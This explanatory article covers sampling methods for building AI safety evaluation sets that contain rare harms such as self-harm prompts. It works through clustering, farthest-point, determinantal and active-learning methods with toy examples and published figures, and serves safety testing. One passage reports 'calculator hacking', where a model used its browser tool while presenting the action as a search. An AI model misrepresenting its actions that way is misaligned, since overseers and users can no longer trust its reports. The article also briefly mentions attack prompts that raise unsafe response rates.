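# Diversity-based sampling for safety evaluation sets that cover rare harms

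## What does it mean for an evaluation set to cover a rare harm?

Diversity-based sampling is a family of methods for picking a small, varied subset from a large collection of texts. In AI safety testing, the collection might be millions of messages that people have sent to a chatbot, and the subset a few hundred or a few thousand prompts that developers use to check whether a new model behaves harmfully. Some serious harms hardly ever occur in such collections, so a random sample of ordinary size will usually contain none of them. Developers who test only on that sample can't learn how the model handles those harms.

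An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts or tasks that testers use to score a model's behaviour. Many consist of harmful requests to which the only safe reply is a refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls these sets refusal benchmarks. A red-teaming set is a collection of prompts that people write, find or generate to make a model fail. One collection can serve as both. For example, OpenAI scores its new models on Challenging Prompts, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* as a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

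Coverage here means how much of a stated space of harms an evaluation set contains, so a claim of coverage means very little unless it names that space. Testers sort prompts using a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories, and taxonomies differ in how finely they divide harms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a classifier built at OpenAI to flag undesired text, treats self-harm as a single category. *HarmProfile* (2026) splits it into suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. A set might therefore cover every category in the OpenAI list and still contain nothing about eating disorders.

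Testers select examples from a large unlabelled collection called the pool. People then read the selected examples and assign them to categories, and the labelling budget is the number of examples they can label. Most pools have strong class imbalance, meaning that some categories occur much more often than others. A rare category makes up a very small share of the pool.

### Rare in traffic, in datasets, or as a failure

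The most familiar kind of rarity is low frequency in user traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. Newer counts from much larger products are similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

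Harms that develop between user and assistant are about as scarce. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. In 0.076% of them they found severe potential for "reality distortion", where the assistant confirms a delusion, for example, or invents information. In 0.018% they found signs that a user had actually taken a distorted action, such as sending a message the assistant wrote and regretting it. (These are small shares of very large totals. At a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000.)

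A harm can also be rare in existing datasets because researchers have collected few examples of it, even if it is common among users. People often ask chatbots about their health, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) points out that the evidence on whether the answers are safe comes from clinicians' vignettes, synthetic prompts and simulated patients. A random sample of real conversations would fill that gap quickly if privacy did not prevent researchers from collecting one. Self-harm is rare in both user activity and existing datasets. Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public datasets for it, or for extremely graphic violence, when they began their work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) describes similarly uneven coverage across safety benchmarks, with some categories duplicated and others missing.

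A harm can also be rare because the model seldom produces it, even though the prompt may be common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled response to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. The paper found many queries for which this probability was above zero but below 1%, including some that the model refuses nearly every time. A tester who samples one response per prompt will record such a prompt as safe at least 99 times in 100. In deployment, the risk accumulates over many queries. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When every p is 0.001, the chance is about 1% for ten queries and nearly 100% for ten thousand.

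Williams and colleagues report a mild case from production. GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behavior called "calculator hacking", at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns. The fault was in the response, so sorting the prompts by harm category would probably never have found it.

These situations need different remedies. If a harm is rare in traffic, testers have to go through more traffic or search it more cleverly. If it is missing from datasets, someone has to collect examples of it. If the model rarely fails, the direct remedy is to sample many responses to the same prompts. Diversity-based selection mostly addresses rarity in traffic, because it normally chooses among prompts before anyone has seen how the model responds.

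### How many random draws a rare category takes

If a category makes up a share p of the pool, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one example therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ to fall to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is very nearly 3/p. For self-harm at 0.04% that comes to about 7,500 prompts, and for threatening hate at 0.017% to about 17,600. To expect 50 examples takes 50/p draws, or 125,000 and 294,000. The same sums for the newer figures look like this:

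| Category and unit | Share | Draws for a 95% chance of one | Draws for 50 expected | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, prompts | 0.04% | 7,500 | 125,000 | Markov and colleagues |
| Threatening hate, prompts | 0.017% | 17,600 | 294,000 | Markov and colleagues |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, messages | 0.05% | 6,000 | 100,000 | OpenAI |
| Psychosis or mania, messages | 0.01% | 30,000 | 500,000 | OpenAI |
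| Severe reality distortion potential, conversations | 0.076% | 3,900 | 66,000 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Actual distorted action, conversations | 0.018% | 16,600 | 278,000 | Sharma and colleagues |

Evaluation sets are much smaller than this. Jones and colleagues say a typical one has hundreds to thousands of queries, and two widely used sets that *HarmProfile* lists, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, have 510 and 100. A random sample of a thousand prompts would contain no self-harm about two times in three, and no threatening hate about five times in six.

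The 50-example column is also optimistic, because an expected count of 50 leaves nearly an even chance of getting fewer. To be 95% sure of at least 50, a team would need roughly 155,000 draws for self-harm and 366,000 for threatening hate. The shares behind these figures are rough. A different random sample in the same OpenAI paper gave 0.09% and 0.03%, which would cut the required draws by about half, still far more than most teams can label.

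People don't have to read every sampled conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to grade about 1.3 million conversations. Sampling at that scale can detect much rarer failures, but there is still a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

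Graders also make mistakes, and when a harm is this rare, their false flags outnumber the correct ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a grader catches 99% of self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 0.04% of prompts concern self-harm, only about one flagged prompt in 26 will be a real case. Checking some 1,300 flagged prompts by hand to find 50 real ones is still far less work than reading 125,000. But all 50 will be prompts that the grader can recognise, and those may be the least interesting ones.

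### One example, fifty examples, and different examples

Whether an evaluation set with some self-harm prompts covers that category depends on what the team wants to learn from it.

The weakest standard is presence, which means the set contains at least one example of the category. One example can be enough to prove that a model fails, but a safe response to it is very little evidence that the model would respond safely to other prompts in the category.

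A stricter standard requires enough examples to measure a failure rate, which is the share of prompts, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model behaves harmfully. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) illustrates how precisely 50 examples can measure this rate. It scored 50 responses from each of five conversational systems to people seeking help with technology-facilitated abuse. Claude gave damaging guidance in 24% of its responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3% to 37.4%. The rate was 26% for GPT and 16% for Gemini, and the intervals overlap too much to support a ranking. Even if a system had given no damaging guidance in 50 responses, the same kind of interval would have extended to about 7%.

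Many evaluation sets have fewer than 50 prompts per category. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes SORRY-Bench as having 440 prompts spread evenly over 44 categories. Every category is therefore included, but with only ten prompts, and ten safe responses out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

The strictest standard is variety within the category. Fifty English messages in which an adult explicitly mentions self-harm would give a confidence interval for the failure rate on messages of that sort, but not on hints, eating disorders, or long conversations in which signs of risk appear only near the end. Failure rates can vary widely within a category. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested 11 models on base prompts and on attack prompts within the same harm categories. For suicide, self-harm and dangerous health behaviours, the models gave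 unsafe responses to between 2.1% and 20.0% of the base prompts, and to between 21.7% and 76.3% of the attack prompts. One model's rate rose from 2.8% to 40.0%. A single "self-harm failure rate" for that model would depend mostly on which prompts the evaluator picked.

A claim that an evaluation set is varied needs to say what varies, just as a claim that it covers every category needs to say which categories. SORRY-Bench includes 20 linguistic variations to test other languages and formats. These vary how someone asks, but not who is asking or what has happened to them.

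### Why finding test examples differs from training a classifier

Most methods for finding rare examples come from active learning, which means choosing which examples to label next, usually using a model trained on the labels so far. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a pool of unlabelled examples and a small labelled set that has at least one example of every class. Researchers train a classifier on the labelled set, use a selection rule to pick a batch from the pool, and have people label it. They then add the batch to the labelled set and repeat the process until the labelling budget runs out.

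The selection rule might be uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples whose labels the current classifier is least sure of, or diversity sampling, which picks examples that differ from one another or are spread over the pool. Researchers usually measure how much two texts differ by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when a model treats the texts as similar.

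Active learning aims to train the best possible classifier within the labelling budget, so the labelled examples are only a means to that end, whereas an evaluation set is used for the examples themselves. A classifier can score well while missing a rare harm entirely. One that never flags threatening hate is still right about that category on 99.983% of OpenAI's sampled prompts, though this is an extreme case, and people who work with imbalanced data know to use better measures than accuracy. A subtler problem is what Lesci and Vlachos, following earlier work, call the missed cluster effect. If the first few self-harm examples all resemble each other, the classifier becomes confident about everything far away from them. Uncertainty sampling then keeps refining the border around that first group, and the budget can run out before it finds a single example from another group. The classifier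 may improve with every round while this happens, but an evaluation set made from the same labels would have no examples from the other groups.

The procedure also requires testers to start with at least one labelled example of each class, called a seed example, which they can use to search for more. Finding the first seed example of a rare category by random sampling has the same 7,500-draw problem.

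Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Active Testing* that active testing, the selection of test examples, needs different rules from active learning, the selection of training examples. Many active-learning rules avoid examples with noise that more data could not remove, since a classifier learns little from them. That noise still contributes to a model's error, so testers cannot ignore it. In an experiment on images of clothing, mutual information, a popular active-learning rule, gave worse estimates of a model's error than a simpler rule that did not avoid noisy examples. Selection can also bias the estimate, because examples on which a model is unsure tend to be harder than average. A test made of them overstates the model's error unless testers reweight the results, and Kossen and colleagues provide the weights.

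Even active testing aims to estimate a fixed model's average error over the pool, rather than to cover rare harms, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) keeps that aim. If a model failed on every threatening-hate prompt in OpenAI's traffic, its overall failure rate would rise by at most 0.017 percentage points. A test can estimate the average almost exactly without containing one such prompt, so a team that cares about the category needs a selection rule that explicitly includes it.

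## How do clustering and diversity-maximising selection work?

Most clustering and diversity-based methods choose prompts using only the distances between their embeddings. If those distances don't separate prompts involving a rare harm from other prompts, these methods can't target that harm.

A small made-up pool shows how the two methods differ. It has 100 prompts, and each embedding is a single number. Two common kinds of request make up most of the pool, with 60 prompts spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and 37 from 10 to 11. One junk prompt, perhaps a string of garbled characters, is at 40. The last two prompts are examples of a rare harm. In one version of the pool, both are at 20, far from everything else. In the other, both are at 10.3, among the ordinary prompts. In either version, three random draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − (97 × 96)/(100 × 99), or about 6%.

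### Clusters with a quota

A simple approach is to divide the pool into clusters and label a fixed number of prompts from each. The usual algorithm is k-means, which looks for k clusters C₁ to Cₖ that minimise

Σ_c Σ_{x ∈ C_c} ‖x − μ_c‖²

where μ_c is the average of the embeddings in cluster c. It starts with k centres, assigns every prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The sum never goes up, so the procedure always stops, though sometimes at a clustering that is far from the best one.

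Suppose a team then labels q random prompts from each cluster. A prompt's inclusion probability, the chance that the procedure picks it, is q divided by the size of its cluster. This favours prompts in small clusters. Take a pool of 10,000 prompts with 20 harmful ones, and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample would contain one harmful prompt on average. With 100 clusters and five labels from each, the team would get five harmful prompts if all 20 had a cluster to themselves. But if the 20 sat inside a cluster of 400, the expected number would be 5 × 20/400, or 0.25, which is worse than random sampling. (A quota proportional to cluster size would avoid that loss, but it would also give up the gain.)

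Some methods take the prompt nearest each cluster's centre instead of a random one, as Fairstein, Karnin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Class Balancing for Efficient Active Learning in Imbalanced Datasets*. That prompt is the most typical in its cluster, so these methods are poor at finding a harm that is unusual within its cluster.

On the line, with the rare prompts at 20, the best division into three clusters puts the junk prompt in its own cluster and merges the rare prompts with the 37 ordinary ones. This happens because the distances are squared. Joining the rare prompts to the ordinary group adds about 171 to the sum of squares, while joining them to the junk prompt would add about 267. The prompt nearest the merged cluster's centre, at 10.99, is the ordinary one at 11, and a random pick from that cluster would be a rare prompt only 2 times in 39, or 5%. Four clusters would be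 enough to separate the rare prompts, but nobody knows the right number before labelling.

*DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the first texts to label when no labels exist. It notes that k-means is popular because it is simple and efficient, but that outliers can distort it. Density-based methods deal with outliers by preferring texts that have many close neighbours, or by leaving isolated texts out of every cluster. DEUCE needs at least three similar documents to form a cluster, a rule that would exclude both the junk prompt and the two prompts at 20.

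Fairstein and colleagues try to correct the clustering by changing the weights in the sum. They train a classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to predict how likely each text is to belong to the rare class, and sort the pool into ten bins by that probability. Each text gets a weight of 1/b, where b is the number of texts in its bin. If the lowest bin holds 9,000 prompts and the highest holds 20, each of those 20 counts 450 times as much as a prompt in the lowest bin, which makes the clustering more likely to put centres near them. This only helps if the classifier already gives rare prompts higher scores than common ones, and the experiments began with five labelled examples of each class.

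### Taking the farthest point

Greedy k-centre selection goes after whichever prompt the current selection represents worst. The aim is to choose a set S of k prompts that minimises the covering radius

r(S) = maxᵢ min_{j ∈ S} d(i, j)

which is the largest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest selected prompt. The algorithm starts with any prompt. It measures how far every other prompt is from its nearest selected one, adds the prompt for which this distance is largest, and repeats until it has k.

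Farthest-point selection starts at 0 on the line and then picks the junk prompt at 40. The two rare prompts at 20 are now 20 away from both picks, farther than any other prompt, so the algorithm picks one of them third. The other rare prompt is then at distance zero from a selected one, so the algorithm leaves it until last. Farthest-point selection can therefore find a seed example from an isolated group, but it won't provide the 50 examples a team needs to measure a failure rate.

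With the rare prompts at 10.3, the algorithm again picks 0 and then 40, but its third pick is now 11. The next two are 1 and 10, in either order, followed by 10.5 and a prompt near 0.5. The algorithm keeps halving the largest remaining gap, and an ordinary prompt is always closer to the middle of that gap than the rare ones are. The first 30 picks include neither rare prompt, whereas 30 random draws would include at least one 51% of the time.

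Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, proved that this greedy method always comes within a factor of two of the optimum. He measured the largest distance inside any cluster, but much the same argument works for the covering radius. If the algorithm picks k prompts and ends with a covering radius of h, some unselected prompt is h away from its nearest pick. The picks are also at least h away from each other, because the algorithm always took the farthest prompt available. These k + 1 prompts are therefore all at least h apart. For any choice of k centres, two of these prompts must share a centre, and at least one of the two is h/2 or more away from it. So no selection of k prompts can have a radius below h/2. Gonzalez also showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor for distances in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists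 doubt.

This guarantee applies to the radius, not to which groups get a pick. In the toy pool with the rare prompts at 20, greedy selection has a covering radius of 10 after three picks, because the prompt at 10 is that far from both 0 and 20. The best possible radius is 9, which requires selecting a prompt from the large group, the prompt at 11 and the junk. The prompt at 11 is close enough to cover the rare prompts, so this optimal selection contains none of them, while the slightly worse greedy selection contains one.

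Active learning took up this idea under the name core-set selection, which means choosing a subset so that every example in the pool lies close to a selected one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave it a theoretical justification. They compared a classifier's average loss over the whole pool with its average loss on the selected examples, and showed that with probability at least 1 − γ the difference is at most

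δ(λₗ + λ_μLC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here δ is the covering radius, n is the size of the pool, L is the largest possible loss and C is the number of classes. The two λ terms limit how quickly the loss and the label probabilities can change across the space. A smaller covering radius gives a tighter bound, so an extra label improves the bound only if it reduces the radius.

The theorem assumes that the classifier has zero loss on the selected examples, which Sener and Savarese admit is not entirely realistic. I expect the λ assumption to matter more for rare harms.

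 It requires nearby prompts to have similar labels, and a harmful prompt in the middle of an ordinary group breaks that requirement.

Sener and Savarese also knew that outliers were a weakness of the method. Their full version uses a slower solver that can leave up to 0.01% of the pool uncovered. In the line example, letting the solver ignore one prompt would remove the junk. In chatbot traffic, the same allowance could remove a whole harm category, since OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Distance alone isn't enough to tell which isolated prompts are worthless.

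### Adding up similarity over the whole pool

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It scores a selection S by

F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j ∈ S} sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompts i and j, and the sum runs over the whole pool. Each prompt contributes its similarity to the selected prompt that represents it best. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds whichever prompt raises the sum most.

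This score is submodular, so adding a prompt to a selection never raises the score more than adding it to a subset of that selection. *SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard guarantee for such functions, a factor of 1 − 1/e. For facility location with non-negative similarities, greedy selection therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

That percentage refers to the total, and a rare harm contributes very little to it. If 20 prompts in a pool of 10,000 are harmful, they account for 0.2% of the terms. With similarities between 0 and 1, a selection that doesn't represent those 20 at all loses at most 20 points out of a possible 10,000. Even an optimal selection might therefore leave them out.

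This happens on the line with the rare prompts at 20, if two prompts at distance d have similarity e⁻ᵈ. The first pick, from the middle of the large group, adds about 47 to the score, and the second, from the middle of the other group, adds about 29. A rare prompt would now add 2, one point for each of the two prompts at that spot, but another pick from the large group adds 4 because it represents the group's edge a little better. The algorithm makes four such picks, then picks a rare prompt seventh and the junk eighth. Unlike greedy k-centre, it picks a rare prompt before the junk, because there are two rare prompts.

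Sener and Savarese found a related problem in their image experiments, where selecting the centres of k-median clusters did poorly. These centres minimise a sum of distances rather than the largest distance. They suggest that the initial random sample already covered the areas around the centres, so the new labels missed the tails of the data.

Kothawade and colleagues offer a way to change what the sum rewards, provided that a team has some seed examples. One of their formulas, for a selection A and a set of seed examples Q, is

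Σᵢ min(max_{j ∈ A} sᵢⱼ, max_{j ∈ Q} sᵢⱼ)

The second term caps each prompt's contribution at its similarity to the nearest seed. Ordinary prompts unlike the seeds now contribute almost nothing, however well the selection represents them, so the 9,980 no longer outweigh the 20. But a harmful prompt unlike any seed also contributes almost nothing. A related formula counts only the improvement over prompts the team already has, which would suit someone extending an existing evaluation set.

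### Determinants and volumes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over subsets that favours varied ones. According to Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, these models of repulsion arise in quantum physics and random matrix theory. A DPP gives each subset S a probability proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of a table with an entry for every pair of items in S. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) separates this table into quality and similarity. If the entries are Lᵢⱼ = qᵢsᵢⱼqⱼ, and each item has similarity 1 to itself, the determinant for two items is

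q₁²q₂²(1 − s₁₂²)

Two unrelated prompts with s = 0 keep the full score, while two near-duplicates with s = 0.95 keep less than 10% of it. The quality values could come from a harm classifier, so that prompts likely to be harmful are selected more often. A k-DPP is the same distribution restricted to subsets of size k.

The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the selected vectors span. Adding a vector that points in a new direction makes the box larger, while adding a near-copy leaves it almost flat. This favours unusual prompts, but a k-DPP still samples at random, and large groups offer many more possible subsets. On the line, with equal quality and the same e⁻ᵈ similarity, a 3-DPP includes a rare prompt at 20 about 11% of the time, which is only slightly better than 6%.

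A team could instead look for the single most likely subset. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar (2012) explain in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* that this problem is NP-hard. People often use greedy algorithms for it because the score, the logarithm of the determinant, is submodular, as Han, Kambadur and colleagues (2017) note in *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes*. But adding a near-duplicate can lower the score. For a general class of DPPs in which this can happen, Gillenwater and colleagues offer an algorithm that guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible score.

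For subsets of a fixed size k, *Composable Core-sets for Determinant Maximization* (2019) gives eᵏ as the best known approximation factor and adds that exponential growth in k is unavoidable. For 100 prompts, eᵏ is about 10⁴³, but the determinant multiplies together one factor for each prompt, so this is equivalent to losing a factor of about 2.7 per prompt. *Composable Coresets for Determinant Maximization* (2023) shows that, for the greedy algorithm, replacing any one selected item with an unselected one can increase the volume by a factor of at most 1 + √k, or 11 when k is 100. All these results concern the spread of the selection as a whole, so a selection can satisfy any of them without including a single example of the harm that a team is looking for.

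### BADGE: diversity among gradients

The methods above can run on fixed embeddings. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced BADGE, which builds a new embedding space from the current classifier in every round to combine diversity sampling with uncertainty sampling.

It first trains a classifier on a small random sample. For each unlabelled prompt x, it takes the classifier's predicted label ŷ, treats that label as correct, and computes how the classifier's last layer would change if it trained on the result. This gradient becomes the prompt's embedding. It has one block for each class i:

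(pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ]) z(x)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, the bracket equals 1 for the predicted class and 0 otherwise, and z(x) is the network's internal representation of the prompt. Unsure predictions give long vectors and confident ones give short vectors. With two classes, a 50% prediction gives a length of 0.71‖z‖, and a 99% prediction gives 0.014‖z‖, which is 50 times shorter.

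BADGE then selects a batch using the seeding step of k-means++, an improved way to choose starting points for k-means. This step draws each new point with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest point already drawn. Ash and colleagues also considered sampling from a k-DPP, which gave almost identical accuracy but was much slower.

The seeding rule balances group size against distance. If we apply it directly to the toy pool, with the first pick at 0 and the rare prompts at 20, the second pick has a 63% chance of coming from the group at 10 to 11, a 25% chance of being the junk, and a 12% chance of being a rare prompt. After three picks, the chance of having a rare prompt is about 27%.

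In gradient space, a prompt's position also depends on what the classifier currently predicts. Suppose the classifier is 99% sure that a group of harmful prompts is harmless. Their vectors shrink towards zero, like those of all the other prompts it confidently calls harmless, so BADGE will rarely choose them. Ash and colleagues prove that the gradient for the predicted label is never longer than the gradient for the true label, so its length is a conservative estimate of how much the classifier would learn from the true label. For these misjudged prompts, however, their formula gives a true gradient 99 times longer than the estimate. The estimate is worst when the classifier is confidently wrong, which also causes the missed cluster effect.

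### Fixing the distance instead of the number

A team can also decide in advance how different the selected prompts must be, and let the size of the set follow from that. The team picks a threshold θ and draws a graph in which each prompt is a node and an edge joins any two prompts closer than θ. An independent set is a selection of prompts with no edges between them, so it contains no near-duplicates. A maximum independent set is the largest such selection.

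In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) use this method to shorten existing benchmarks. They write that edges join prompts at or above the threshold distance, but this would select prompts that resemble each other. Their stated aim of removing redundancy requires edges between close pairs. They tried an exact solver and three approximate ones. The greedy solver repeatedly takes the node with the fewest neighbours and deletes those neighbours from the graph. It is not guaranteed to find the largest set.

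To cover rare harms, it is enough to choose a set to which no prompt can be added without creating an edge, even if a larger set exists. Such a set must include at least one prompt from every group that has no edges to the rest of the pool, because otherwise a prompt from that group could still be added. On the line with θ = 2 and the rare prompts at 20, the set has four members, including one rare prompt and one junk prompt. With the rare prompts at 10.3, it has three members, and one of the 39 prompts between 10 and 11 represents the other 38. If that prompt is chosen at random, it is a rare prompt 5% of the time.

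### How far apart a rare group has to be

The table shows each method's chance of selecting at least one rare prompt from the toy pool. Each method picks three prompts, except that the independent set has four when the rare prompts are at 20.

| Method | Rare prompts at 20 | Rare prompts at 10.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6% | 6% |
| k-means, one random pick from each of three clusters | 5% | 5% |
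| Greedy facility location | 0% | 0% |
| 3-DPP sample | 11% | 6% |
| k-means++ seeding, starting at 0 | 27% | 5% |
| Greedy k-centre, starting at 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Independent set, θ = 2 | 100% | 5% |

Facility location and k-means add up a term for every prompt, so a small group has little influence unless it is very far away. Greedy k-centre depends only on the worst-represented prompt, so one isolated prompt has as much influence as a thousand. This is why it reaches the rare prompts at 20 and why it reaches the junk first. In the right-hand column, no method does noticeably better than random sampling, and the farthest-point method does worse.

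Let g be the distance from the rare group to the nearest prompt outside it. A selection whose covering radius is smaller than g must contain a rare prompt, since otherwise every rare prompt would be at least g away from its nearest pick. By Gonzalez's result, greedy k-centre meets this condition whenever g is more than twice the smallest radius possible with k picks. With the rare prompts at 20, g is 9. Four picks can bring the radius down to about 0.5, so greedy selection with four picks is certain to include at least one rare prompt. With the rare prompts at 10.3, the nearest ordinary prompt is less than 0.006 away, and a team would have to select nearly the whole pool to get the radius below that.

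Greedy k-centre also selects other outliers, which take up part of the labelling budget. If a pool contains 5,000 garbled or otherwise peculiar prompts, each farther from its neighbours than the rare harm is, it may use up a budget of 1,000 labels without reaching the harm. Removing obvious junk beforehand helps, as long as the filter doesn't also remove strange but genuine requests.

All of these distances depend on the embedding. Ash and colleagues found that core-set selection often did worse than random sampling on complex data when the network's design didn't suit the task, and they blamed representations that weren't meaningful. So the rare category has to be separate from common ones in the embedding space the method uses, however different the prompts look to a reader.

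## Does diversity sampling find rare classes in controlled tests?

Researchers can test whether a selection method finds rare examples by running it on a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels, reveal them only for the examples the method picks, and count how many of those belong to the rare class. The baseline is random sampling, which should find about a tenth of the rare examples if it picks a tenth of the pool.

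In controlled tests, diversity sampling alone has mostly done little better than random sampling. It does much better when it also has a target, such as a few seed examples, or something to avoid, such as a large labelled set of common classes. Most of the tests used images, and their rare classes usually made up at least 1% of the pool. Classes that common are far easier to find than self-harm prompts at 0.04%.

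### Diversity with nothing to aim at

Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *GALAXY*, built a test from CIFAR-100, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in 100 equal classes. They kept one class of 500 images as the rare class and merged the other 99 into one common class, so the imbalance was 1:99. Each method labelled 100 images per round, up to 5,000 in total. The eight baselines included random sampling, uncertainty sampling, SIMILAR and BADGE.

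Zhang and colleagues report that BADGE, and a similar method called BAIT, collected labels with roughly the same class imbalance as the pool. At 1:99, that means about 50 rare images among 5,000 labels, which is what random sampling would find. (The paper plots its counts instead of listing them, and the team could afford only one run each of BADGE and BAIT.)

*Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification* (Brangbour, Bruneau and colleagues, 2022) tested clustering more directly, and on text. The study used 10,000 tweets posted by people around Houston at the time of Hurricane Harvey in 2017. About 6% of them revealed whether the writer was in a flooded area. The team grouped the tweets into 29 clusters by text and 28 by place and time, then combined the two groupings into 787 smaller clusters. One algorithm sampled from the top-ranked clusters. It first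 ranked them by how compact and well separated they were, and later also by how unsure a model was about their tweets. Each run started with no labels and ended with 2,500, a quarter of the pool.

The variants that treated tweets in the same cluster as similar did not find a significantly larger share of the flood tweets than random sampling did. Brangbour and colleagues suspect that the clusters did not match the minority class well. This seems plausible, because a cluster based on place and time would group a tweet about rising water with a tweet about dinner if both came from the same street in the same hour.

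Another variant did much better. It linked each tweet to its nearest neighbours, spread the known labels along the links, and picked the tweets whose predicted labels were least certain. By the end it had found more than 60% of the flood tweets. The paper reports that this tripled minority recall, the share of minority examples found. But a random quarter of the pool should contain about 25% of the flood tweets, so the gain is closer to 2.4 times. This variant used clusters only to help choose the first batch, and giving them more influence in later rounds made the results worse.

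The hidden labels in this study were not very reliable. People had labelled only 1,820 of the tweets, and a classifier labelled the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, was 0.74. Some of the tweets counted as flood tweets were therefore probably about something else, and real flood tweets that the classifier missed were not counted.

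### Why uncertainty sampling picks common examples

The successful variant in the flood study is a form of uncertainty sampling, which often fails when the imbalance is more extreme. A classifier gives each example a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to the rare class, and uncertainty sampling selects the examples with scores near 0.5 for labeling. If 0.5 fell exactly on the boundary between rare and common examples, about half of those selected would be rare. But a classifier that has seen very few rare examples usually misplaces the boundary, and common examples are so numerous that a small error is enough to make them the majority of those near 0.5.

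Suppose a classifier ranks 10,000 prompts perfectly, with the 100 harmful ones at the top, but the prompt it scores at 0.5 is at rank 2,000. If uncertainty sampling selects the 100 least certain prompts, it takes those between ranks 1,950 and 2,050, which are all harmless. Selecting the 100 top-ranked prompts instead would find every harmful one.

GALAXY uses the same ranking but searches for the border where the labels change. It starts with one prompt labelled harmful and one labelled harmless, then gets a label for the prompt halfway between them. If that prompt is harmless, the border must be higher up, so GALAXY repeats the step on the upper half and continues until it finds the border. In the example, this takes about 14 labels. GALAXY then labels outwards from the border in both directions, so roughly half of the next 86 labels go to harmful prompts. In total, more than 40 of the 100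 labelled prompts would be harmful, compared with none for uncertainty sampling and one for random sampling.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for the halving step. Suppose the first z halvings all hit common examples and n′ examples remain. The expected ratio of rare to common labels is then at least

½ log₂ n′ / (z + ½ log₂ n′)

even though the ratio in the stretch being searched is at most 1 to 2ᶻ. With z = 7 and n′ = 128, the labels contain at least one rare example for every three common ones, while the stretch itself contains at most one for every 128. The proof assumes that the classifier ranks every rare example above every common one, though a second theorem allows for some random errors.

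In the CIFAR-100 test, GALAXY collected a much more balanced set than uncertainty sampling did. It also trained better classifiers with fewer labels. On photographs of house numbers, where about 7% of the images belonged to the rare class, it needed 1,700 labels to reach 92% balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy), and the next best method needed 2,500.

GALAXY wasn't the best at finding rare examples, however. In a test with two rare classes that each made up 10% of the pool, SIMILAR found more rare examples, and so did a simple rule of picking whatever looks most likely to be rare. Zhang and colleagues still rank these two methods lower, because classifiers trained on the examples these methods selected were less accurate. A team building an evaluation set might prefer the methods that find more. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to examples that were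 not representative enough, and a set of harmful prompts that all resemble each other would have the same fault.

GALAXY also can't start halving until it has a labeled example from each side of the border. At a ratio of 1:99, a random first batch of 100 images contains a rare one 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 random chatbot prompts would contain one about self-harm only 4% of the time. Because each label determines the next pick, several people can't label a batch at the same time.

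### Starting from a few seeds

SIMILAR avoids the first of these problems by requiring seed examples. Besides the seed-based formula in the previous section, Kothawade and colleagues tested a cheaper one. For a selection A and a set of seeds Q, it is

Σ_{i ∈ Q} max_{j ∈ A} sᵢⱼ + Σ_{j ∈ A} max_{i ∈ Q} sᵢⱼ

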